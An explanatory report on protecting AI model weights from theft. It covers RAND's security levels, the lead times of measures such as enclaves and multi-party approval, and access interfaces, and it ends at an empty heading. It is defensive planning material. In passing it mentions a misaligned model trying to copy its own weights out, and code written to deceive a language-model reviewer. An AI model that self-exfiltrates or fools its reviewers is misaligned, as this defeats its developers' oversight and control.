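# Protecting AI model weights from theft: which security measures take months and which take years

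## What is being protected, from whom, and to what standard

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, gradually adjusting the numbers until the model performs well. The weights are stored as a set of files, up to terabytes in size for the largest models. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, limits or knowledge. Weight security is the part of information security that tries to prevent this. Its main concern is exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system without permission.

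Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. The study sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five matching levels. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, RAND described this work as a standard that many frontier laboratories (the developers of the most capable models) now use. RAND is judging its own influence, but the draft standard and the outside assessments that followed do use its levels.

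### The file and its copies

To rebuild a frontier model, a rival needs the chips, the training data and the methods. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who already has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan by which the model combines its numbers. In 2024 RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

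Stolen weights are easier to use than stolen know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a weight file gives its new owner a working capability at once, whereas a training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. They add that a good method can be worth more in the long run, because it carries over to later models. Theft also removes the developer's controls. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that whoever steals the weights can undo the developer's pre-release safety training. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports RAND cites concern Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

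A developer usually has more than one copy to guard. RAND considered five environments: training, research on large trained models, internal use by the company's own staff, the public service that handles customers' requests, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. The copies are therefore spread across training clusters, the storage that holds their checkpoints (snapshots saved during a training run), servers that answer customers, and research machines. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. The copies may also be of different models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the spring of 2026, lists versions that companies keep for internal work: models without safeguards, models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and variants with extra training to bring out dangerous abilities. Losing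 some of these would be worse than losing the product on sale, and the company may never have evaluated them.

The size of model weights is the defender's one natural advantage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that drew on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and sending it out unnoticed is difficult. Transferring one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about three months at one megabit per second. Ideas lack this protection, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which most current language models rest, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

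Weights are also easier to protect because few tasks require anyone to read the whole weight file. Researchers can query the model through a software interface that doesn't expose the weights. By contrast, many researchers and engineers must know the model's architecture to do their jobs, and code and documents are spread across laptops, chat messages and people's memories.

The size of the weights file gives only limited protection. It does little to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, since a single portable drive can hold several terabytes. It does nothing to prevent distillation, in which an outsider trains an imitation on the model's answers without access to the file. A commercial model also normally has to be reachable over the internet, so the copies that serve customers cannot be protected by the simplest form of isolation, an air gap (having no network connection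 to the outside world).

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, taking over existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for example through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation and exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The remaining four are nontrivial access to data or networks (such as reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions or crossing an air gap), unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

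These are often independent routes to the same file, so a strong defense against one does not make up for a weak defense against another. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable, mentioned by RAND, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also notes that the breach of the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

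RAND defines five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop the attacker class with the same number and includes the measures of all lower levels.

| Attacker class | Rough upper scale of one operation | Matching level of defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
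| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or a member of staff with far fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
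| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

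An OC4 attacker has ten times the budget of an OC3 attacker, but also has legal cover and the power to intercept communications, which matter more than the table suggests because no criminal group can buy them. OC4 and OC5 differ in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. RAND says the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers the handful they care about most. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how highly a foreign government prioritizes stealing its model. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, requiring only a plausible claim that the defenses would work rather than a likelihood that they would.

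Higher security levels require different kinds of protection as well as more of it. At SL3 the developer cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, hardens the interfaces they use and starts a programme against insider threats. At SL4 it stops relying on software alone at critical points and moves those protections into hardware. At SL5 it keeps all weights except those in production use on a completely isolated network, protected as strictly as top-secret intelligence. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible, though its experts were divided, and warned that some of the work might take years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since described a restricted kind of facility, for running models but not training them, and argues that developers could build it with proven technology.

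The framework is based on structured expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people: six national security officials, six people from the information security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The team kept an attack vector on its list if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several reported cases that were not public. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. They saw the draft scores, objected where they disagreed, and debated some of them in workshops. A measure against a given vector went into the lowest level whose attacker class scored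 above 1. The team then adjusted the levels by discussion, without a formula.

The scores are expert judgements rather than measurements, and RAND presents them that way. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and the published figure is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion. No trial has shown that companies at SL3 lose fewer weights than companies at SL2. The judgements are firmest at the bottom of the scale, where the experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. They are weakest at the top, because an assessment built on public cases will tend to underrate advanced state attackers. Several national security interviewees said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND rated eight of the 38 vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and a security team that has dealt only with criminals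 may never have encountered them.

The experts agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which of them contribute most to security, which is awkward for anyone short of time. RAND's lists describe a finished defence at each level, but they do not rank the measures within it, and RAND never meant them as a complete standard.

### The deadline

The value of the weights may rise sharply before the strongest defences are ready. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) names as a primary use case a laboratory that is approaching fully automated AI research and development. A model at that stage would be valuable mainly for speeding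 up research inside the company, including research on its own successors, and less for answering customers. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal it. The same shift makes isolation more practical, since a model that works mostly for its own developer needs less access to the open internet.

People disagree about how near that stage is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Thiergart and colleagues also quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation. Both companies have a commercial interest in seeming close, and OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the experts surveyed gave a median date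 of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, on condition that it arrives this century. That date is not directly comparable with the companies' dates, because the survey required a system to beat most top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is harder than automating AI research.

The gap between these views matters a great deal for planning. OpenAI's date is seventeen months away, counting from October 2026. A measure with a three-year lead time (the time from the decision to adopt it until it works in daily use) would not protect anything until autumn 2029, even if begun now. If the timeline runs to mid-century, almost any measure is quick enough. A developer that starts too early wastes money and some convenience, but one that starts too late cannot make up the lost years with money, which is why the task force put facilities, hardware and other slow items first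 in its draft.

### Where the laboratories stand

Public estimates of the laboratories' current security levels are informed guesses. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force and so talks to many of the companies, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that nobody states these levels publicly. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated essay that examines the companies' own claims, takes a similar view. Its guess is that OpenAI is slightly above SL2. It finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible, but calls xAI's claim that a motivated non-state actor could not steal its critical model information very implausible.

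The newer estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is higher. It puts frontier companies at a posture "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and notes that Anthropic has some SL4-type measures, including a rule that machines run only approved programs and a limit on outgoing bandwidth. However, Anthropic enforces the bandwidth limit in the network, while RAND's SL4 requires hardware. The estimate is most of a level above Thiergart's from a year earlier, but the two used different methods and neither drew on an audit, so the difference may not reflect a real gain. The essay also gives reasons to doubt the SL3 label. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model the company was releasing only to selected users. This meant using the running model, not obtaining its weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders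 and people who borrow their access.

IAPS found that AI data centres were not on track to withstand advanced nation-state threats. The newer estimate does not contradict this, since SL3 is not designed to stop such attacks.

Attackers are also becoming more capable. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, months and dollars, and its scores reflect what attackers with those resources could achieve in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. Nevo expects that AI models able to run a whole intrusion without a skilled human will spread, possibly within a year. A laboratory that meets the 2024 list for SL3 could then face attackers who have only a criminal group's budget but use methods that RAND assigned to a higher class.

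## How to tell a months measure from a years measure

RAND's levels group measures by the attacker they should stop, so a single level includes both quick and slow measures. At SL4, RAND asks for both strong random passwords and confidential computing, which means processing data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator and main software cannot read. A security team can enforce the passwords in weeks, but confidential computing needs chips that support it and software adapted to those chips. A developer with a deadline therefore has to sort the measures again by how long each one takes.

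A planner can tell a months measure from a years measure by breaking it into separate jobs and identifying what kind of work each job is, who has to do it, and which other jobs must finish first. The measure's lead time is the length of whichever chain of dependent jobs takes the most time in total, since the other jobs can run alongside it.

### Seven kinds of work

Changes to settings and rules are the quickest to make. If its tools already support it, a company can set up a second approval for copying weight files in days or weeks. Rules take longer when they change how researchers work. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration, and a company's managers are likely to have the same argument before approving such measures.

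Writing software usually takes months. At SL3, for example, staff may use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. Engineers have to build that interface with as little outside code as possible, test it, and then switch every tool that reads the weight files directly to the new interface.

Buying equipment adds time for ordering, delivery and inspection. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every network link between sites, each validated to a federal cryptography standard. It also calls for companies to inspect critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

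Hiring and vetting are harder to speed up with money. RAND says an SL4 security team should have experience with state attackers, which few people outside government have. Staff who will work near the weights need background checks, and the company first needs investigators and lawyers to run them.

Construction and accreditation take even longer. The draft standard puts SL5 systems in rooms built to the rules for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), the type of room the US government uses for highly classified material. Builders have to build electromagnetic shielding into the structure as far as they can. IAPS found that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later at all. A developer that is still designing a data centre can therefore have such a room sooner than one whose data centre is already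 running. Someone must then certify the room. The draft lets the company's own security chief do this, which avoids a wait for a government inspector, but Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

A chip's security features must be in its design before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say that these features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while the vendor is still planning the chip's architecture. A customer who asks even a month after tapeout has to wait for the next generation of chips.

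Research has no reliable lead time. The draft requires developers to screen incoming data for hostile content, such as text written to take control of a model, but says that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker. Even successful research may stop well short of a product. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes government-funded work on secure AI hardware that would reach at least level 5 of 9 on the technology readiness scale. At that readiness level, the parts work in realistic tests, but a manufacturer would still have to turn them into something a data centre can buy.

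The weight enclave, an isolated zone that holds the weights and only the systems that must read them, takes as long to complete as its slowest part. The draft standard requires a rule that nothing runs without approval, software to test and sign approved code, shielded racks, vetted staff, a SCIF-type room, and accelerators (the specialised chips that run the model) with security features that current products lack. A developer could finish the rule and the software within a year. Its cluster would then be better protected, but it would not be an SL5 enclave until the room and the chips were ready, and hiring more software engineers would not speed those up.

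### When someone else has to do the work

A measure takes longer when another organisation controls part of it, because the developer cannot set that organisation's priorities. Chip vendors are the clearest example. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing standards, notes that only a few companies supply the key AI hardware, which leaves buyers with little bargaining power. A vendor may listen to requests from a laboratory that buys a large share of its output, but the laboratory still has to fit the vendor's schedule.

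A developer that rents its machines from a cloud or data centre company needs that company's agreement to rewire the building or change the guards' instructions. IAPS counts weaknesses that fall between several vendors and providers among the most urgent to fix.

Some of the work depends on governments. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and say that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws to vet staff well enough for SL5. Only the US government and its contractors can get the highest grade of network encryptor. RAND also expected that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to complete SL5. Official guidance is slow to appear as well. As of August 2026, the US standards agency NIST had published only an initial public draft of its security analysis for AI data centres, according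 to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal briefing.

Developers can sometimes choose a version of a measure that they control themselves. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack in which a compromised machine combines individually permitted operations to leak data from the chip. One defence is to have the chip's built-in software check the order of operations, but the vendor would have to provide that check. Alternatively, the developer could run only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole. This complicates the engineering but does not depend on the vendor.

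Two measures in the same building can therefore have very different lead times. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network (the connections through which administrators control the machines) and protecting checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, both in the near term. A developer that runs its own site can start on both now. Securing the links between accelerators would take longer because they have no points where a defender could inspect traffic or enforce a rule, and someone would have to invent such points.

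### Twenty-one measures by lead time

The table applies this method to measures from RAND's benchmarks for SL3 to SL5 and from the draft SL5 standard. Few of them have a published figure, so the last column gives the basis of each estimate:

- "One-year list" means that the measure is among eight urgent recommendations by RAND (2024), most of which RAND thought feasible within about a year if a company gave them priority.
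- "Five-year example" means that RAND named it as an example of the advanced work that might take about five years.
- "Long-lead list" means that the draft standard includes it among the items that developers must plan years ahead, without a figure for each. The figure in the table is then an inference.
- "Inferred" means that the estimate rests only on the kinds of work involved.

The inferred figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

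| Measure | Depends on | Who controls it | Estimated lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: multi-party authorization (two or more people must approve a sensitive action) | Rules, software | Developer | 1–6 months | Inferred |
| SL3: automated detection of unusual activity | Logs, software, analysts | Developer | 6–12 months | Inferred |
| SL3: all copies of the weights on a few central systems | Search for copies, rules, software | Developer | Up to a year | One-year list |
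| SL3: fewer people with access | Rules, other ways to do the same work | Developer | Up to a year | One-year list |
| SL3: hardened interfaces to the weights | Software | Developer | Up to a year | One-year list |
| SL3: insider threat program (vetting, monitoring and response for harm by staff) | Hiring, legal advice, software | Developer | Up to a year | One-year list |
| SL3: advanced red-teaming (outside experts attack the system to test it) | Budget, an elite external team | Developer, testing firm | Up to a year | One-year list |
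| SL4: only approved programs may run | Software inventory, rules, tools | Developer | 6–12 months | Inferred |
| SL4: confidential computing | Suitable chips, adapted software | Chip vendor, cloud provider, developer | A year or more | One-year list, as its hardest item |
| SL4: advanced insider threat program with integrity tests | Hiring, vetting, legal advice | Developer, within employment law | 1–2 years | Inferred |
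| SL4: hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data | Equipment, changes to the network | Developer, supplier, data centre operator | 1–3 years | Inferred; also a five-year example |
| SL4: source-code audit of device hardware | Vendors' code, specialists | Hardware vendors | 2 years or more | Inferred |
| SL5 draft: two encryptors on links between sites | Validated equipment | Suppliers; government for the top grade | 1–2 years | Long-lead list |
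| SL5 draft: shielded racks | Equipment, fitting of power and cooling | Suppliers, data centre operator | 1–2 years | Long-lead list |
| SL5 draft: five tiers of staff vetting | Investigators, interviews, legal advice | Developer, perhaps government | 1–2 years in private form; unknown with government | Long-lead list |
| SL5 draft: SCIF-type rooms with TEMPEST protection (against leaking electromagnetic signals) | Site, construction, accreditation | Builder, certifying officer | 2 years or more | Long-lead list |
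| SL5 draft: accelerators that deny the host machine access to their memory | Chip design | Chip vendor | 3 years or more | Long-lead list |
| SL5 draft: complete weight enclave | All of the SL5 items above except the encryptors | Developer, builder, chip vendor | 3 years or more | Long-lead list |
| SL5 benchmark: completely isolated network for weights outside production | Equipment, construction, new ways of working | Developer, data centre operator | About 5 years | Five-year example |
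| SL5 benchmark: sealed device that runs a model without releasing its weights | Research, chip design, manufacture | Hardware makers | About 5 years | Five-year example |
| SL5 draft: dependable screening of incoming data | Research | Researchers | Unknown | Open problem in the draft |

Nearly every measure that the developer alone controls takes a year or less. For the inferred rows, this is partly because the method treats outside control as a source of delay. The one-year list supports the pattern independently, since confidential computing, which RAND singled out as the hardest item, also depends most on other companies' products.

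The row for limits on outgoing data is the least certain. RAND listed physical bandwidth limits as an example of long-term work, yet the work looks more like purchasing and rewiring than research. Some of the experts thought such limits very useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A developer with few outside customers would probably finish sooner than one that must keep a busy public service running during the change.

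Many measures also have a weak form that is quick to introduce and a stronger one that takes longer. Multi-party authorization at SL3 can be a software rule that requires a second approval. A company can introduce this in months, but an administrator who controls the software may be able to switch it off. The draft SL5 standard requires at least one approver of an operation on the weights to come from the highest vetting tier, and the company can split the cryptographic key so that no single person can use it. Vetting that approver takes most of the extra time, because the software is not much harder to write. When a company announces that it has adopted multi-party authorization, the lead time and the protection depend on which form it means.

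### Published estimates for each level

Few figures have been published for the lowest security levels, probably because nobody doubts that SL1 and SL2 are achievable. RAND says companies can readily improve at SL1 by adopting stricter configurations and policies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose study concerns research ideas rather than weights, judge that most organisations could quickly carry out the measures at the first two levels of the study's own scale. They describe the third level as more substantial but think developers can probably begin on it today.

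The closest estimate for SL3 is RAND's "within about a year", which applies to most of the eight recommendations if the company prioritizes them. The full SL3 benchmark also includes decoy systems to catch intruders, a secured supply chain and compliance with a federal security standard, so a developer could finish all eight recommendations in a year and still fall short of SL3.

None of these publications gives a separate time estimate for SL4. This gap matters because protection against states starts at that level. The table suggests one to three years for most of the SL4 measures it lists, but a developer also has to make SL4's four independent layers work together, and nobody has published an estimate for that.

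RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and gives only one estimate of how long it might take. It writes in its summary that developing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". The sentence does not name SL5, but SL5 is the level defined by those attackers. RAND offers five years as an example and does not explain how it chose the number. Five years from the report's publication would be 2029.

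The other published dates are close to that one. In May 2025 Thiergart described the task force's mission as making SL5 available to US laboratories within three years (by May 2028), ideally sooner. The draft standard of March 2026 gives 2028 or 2029. Nevo's 2025 essay says the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states and proposes a two-to-three-year national effort.

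This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nevo led the RAND study on which the task force builds, so the dates are not independent. RAND's five years also covers development through to deployment, whereas the task force's date is a goal for being able to reach SL5. Nevo's plan includes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, then full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. Because these steps happen in sequence, serious design problems in the pilots would delay the full-scale sites. IAPS's *After Mythos* has since called for a small pilot to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible for running models and what they cost, which suggests that the basic numbers are still missing.

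### Optionality and the six-month goal

The task force wants developers to have the option of operating at SL5, which it calls optionality, but does not ask them to do so now. This splits the lead time into groundwork and activation. The groundwork consists of the slow items, such as rooms, chips and a vetting system, and a developer starts on it before knowing whether it will need SL5. Activation begins when the developer decides that it does. Working protection would take years from that point without the groundwork, but the draft standard sets a target of no more than six months if the groundwork is in place.

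The groundwork is attractive because much of it costs money without disrupting research. Researchers can keep their usual tools while a shielded room is being built, and the strictest rules start only at activation. Nevo likewise argues that the country as a whole should develop the tools even if nobody deploys all of them immediately, and that developing them does not in itself slow AI progress. He adds that the pilot sites could be used in an emergency to house a model that turns out after training to need much stronger protection than its developer had planned.

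Six months is a goal that no developer has tested. An undated project page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a goal of three to six months. The page lists about 50 participants, compared with 40 in May 2025 and 100 in the draft standard, so it was probably written between the two. Neither document breaks the period down into tasks, but under the draft's rules a developer would have to move its models into enclaves, using encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the enclave's limit. It would also have to end interactive coding on systems with direct access to the weights, and test and sign every program that runs there. A company that had never worked this way might well need longer, because it would be changing its research methods and its security at the same time.

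The option also needs upkeep. The draft requires repeat vetting every 18 months for the lowest tier of staff and every 13 months for the highest. The developer will also replace its first accelerators with newer generations, each of which has to meet the same requirements. A developer that completes the groundwork in 2028 and then stops funding its upkeep may find by 2030 that activation takes much longer than six months.

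To be at SL5 by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, a developer using the full six months for activation would have to begin in September 2027, only eleven months after October 2026. It would need all the groundwork ready by then, including chips whose designs vendors have probably already settled. Thiergart and colleagues list the timely supply of suitable accelerators as an open question, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

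## Finding every copy and cutting the number of people who can reach it

A developer can start protecting existing copies of its weights without waiting for new chips or rooms. It has to find those copies before it restricts access, because an access rule protects only the copies it covers. RAND treats gathering the copies into a few controlled systems as a precondition for many other measures and discusses it as early as SL2.

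### Finding and removing copies

At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to other servers inside the company, but every copy must stay on a server rather than a laptop, and the company must encrypt it and keep the keys in a dedicated key management system. The company must also either block copies that break these rules or search its network for them regularly. At SL3, the weights may exist only in a small number of centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production, so staff can no longer make extra copies for convenience.

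Copies of the same model can be hard to find because they can look quite different. Engineers split weight files into pieces, convert them to other formats and compress them. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight. If the original uses sixteen, the compressed version is a quarter of the size and has a different file fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents), so a search for exact matches will miss it. The security team also has to look for unusually large files, read the logs of programs that load models, and ask researchers where they keep old experiments. Forgotten copies are likely to be in backups, abandoned checkpoints and test servers. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

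The search should also cover old equipment, since someone could recover weights from a discarded or relocated machine. In a separate list of baseline controls, RAND asks companies to track each handover of retired hardware and then destroy it.

If a copy is encrypted, the company can also destroy the key. This makes every file that depends on the key unreadable, including forgotten backups, but it does not affect a copy that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

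The inventory soon goes out of date unless the company also controls new copies. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each new full copy, such as one for a new data centre. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the company records each one.

### Listing everyone who can reach the weights

Some people who lack permission to open the weight files can still get access to the weights. RAND's rules cover what it calls sensitive interactions: reading the weights, changing code that can read them, and changing any code or settings that affect the system's security. An engineer who cannot open the files but can edit a program that reads them could make it send the weights elsewhere. An administrator who can add people to the authorised group can add themselves.

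Programs also have accounts, usually called service accounts, which let a job such as a nightly backup run without anyone logging in. Anyone who can edit the job or read its password has the same access. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company limits who can create or start the automated pipelines that build its infrastructure, because those pipelines can reach stored passwords and keys.

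Some service accounts may now belong to AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to it. A developer that gives agents login details should list those agents as it lists staff.

If the developer rents its computers, the list also extends beyond the company. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no more secure than the company whose computers hold them. Under RAND's SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and machines holding them may not be shared with other organisations. These rules help, but the provider's staff still control the building and usually some of the software that the developer's own software runs on. A contract can oblige the provider to restrict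 those staff, but the developer then depends on the provider to enforce the restrictions.

Once the list exists, the company can usually remove many entries without disrupting anyone's work. SL1 already requires a log of which accounts opened the weights and when, so the company can start with accounts that have not used their access for months. Broad roles also give people access they don't need. If all engineers share one role, someone who needs a test server may also get access to weight storage. OpenAI's internal tool, AccessManager, used a language model to suggest narrower roles, and people checked the suggestions.

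At SL3, everyone's access to the weights expires unless someone renews it. Fewer accounts can therefore open the weights at any moment, which helps if an attacker takes over a laptop. It helps less against a disloyal employee, who can ask for access again. A developer estimating its insider risk should therefore count everyone who is allowed to request access, even if only a few have it on a given day.

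### Interfaces that allow use without copying

SL3 requires copy-resistant access. RAND suggests three kinds of interface for this and limits how many people may use the more flexible ones.

| Way of using the weights | What the user can do | What hinders copying | RAND's suggested limit at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed service | Send text and receive text, or fine-tune through narrow functions | The security team has checked that its functions are hard to abuse | No number; fine-tuning only for trusted researchers |
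| Server with limited output | Run any code on the weights | Results leave too slowly to carry the weights out | 100 people |
| Isolated computer or network | Run any code and see unlimited results inside the room | No outside connections, and no storage devices in or out | 50 people |
| Making a full copy | Set up the model in a new place | Several people must approve each copy | 20 people |

For ordinary use, the reviewed service accepts only text and returns only the model's output. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), RAND suggests two functions. One takes an encoded input and returns the results of the model's last layer. The other takes gradients for that layer (numbers that show how its results should change) and returns the gradients for the input. Researchers can do a lot of training work with these functions without seeing the weights.

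A function can look harmless and still leak the whole model. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position in the file. An engineer could call it in a loop and collect every weight. Code that lets users choose any loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) has the same flaw, because an engineer can write a loss whose value reveals a weight. Reviewers therefore have to consider what someone could learn from millions of calls, and the code has to be short enough for them to check all of it.

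The server with limited output gives researchers more freedom. They can upload any code they like, but only a trickle of data can come out. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour on the whole server meets this target easily, since it allows about 3.5 gigabytes a year. (RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is closer to 890.)

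RAND's other example, a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month, does not meet the target. One researcher could take out 12 gigabytes a year, and 50 accounts, the number RAND gives as a possible maximum, could take out 600. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, because compressed or partial weights may still be useful. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which would take one account more than eight years to remove but 50 compromised accounts only two months. A developer that sets individual quotas therefore also needs a limit on the total.

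The isolated computer suits work that fits neither of the other interfaces. Engineers can run any code and look at as much output as they want, but only in a room that no storage device enters or leaves. RAND assumes that people cannot carry much information out in their heads or on paper. It calls the approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive and harder to scale.

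RAND says that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) gives its users full access to the weights. A developer has to rewrite these tools, move them to an isolated room, or accept an exception to its access limits for each one.

### Requiring a second person

Some people will still need access to the weights themselves or control over the systems that guard them. Multi-party authorization prevents any one of them from acting alone. RAND's SL3 requires it for updating sensitive code and making new copies of the weights. A developer should also require it for opening the raw files, using the decryption keys and changing the list of approvers. Without that last requirement, one person could add a friendly approver and then make the request.

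Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares the idea to a vault that needs two people with two keys, and argues that even new laboratories without large resources can adopt it. In the company's own version, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must then approve the request, and the permission ends automatically after a limited time.

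A company can enforce the rule with an approval workflow or a split key, and Thiergart and colleagues accept either. In an approval workflow, the access system blocks each request until a second authorised person approves it.

With a split key, the company encrypts the weights and divides the key between several people so that one part reveals nothing. In the simplest version, a program combines the key with a random number of the same length, then gives the result to one person and the random number to another. Only someone with both can recover the key. Other versions let any three of five holders recover it, so the company can still decrypt its model if one of them is ill. Splitting the key protects stored files best, because once the holders combine their parts, the whole key is in some machine's memory, and the chips that run the model normally need the decrypted weights.

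Emergency access can undo both methods. Companies often keep a quick route for outages, because a service may fail at night while the second approver is asleep. An attacker can use that route, or cause an outage to get someone else to open it. Under the NIST guidance that the SL5 draft builds on, organisations should weigh the risks of dual approval where public safety requires an immediate response. RAND's SL5 is much stricter. It allows no way to recover a lost key, and staff may not break a security rule even to restore a failed service. A company that cannot accept this can keep two approvers on call and alert the security team whenever anyone uses the emergency route.

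Shared administrators are a less visible weakness. Someone who runs both the approval system and the storage can bypass the approval, and someone who can reset a colleague's login can both request access and approve it. RAND warns about three kinds of bypass: a feature that forces a change through, direct access to files outside the standard tools, and known software flaws. Such gaps are normal in a working company. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that allowing exceptions is sometimes vital for research, with other controls to compensate. In 2025 Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

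A second approver who receives many requests a day from trusted teammates will probably start approving them without reading the reasons. The NIST guidance suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder, but a new approver may know less about the work and be worse at spotting odd requests. Reducing the number of requests seems more dependable, and narrow interfaces make most of them unnecessary.

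Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that people have more time to review important changes. However, Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to deceive a language model reviewing it. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the weight interface take effect, so that several people have time to notice and block them.

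### What the numbers suggest about insiders

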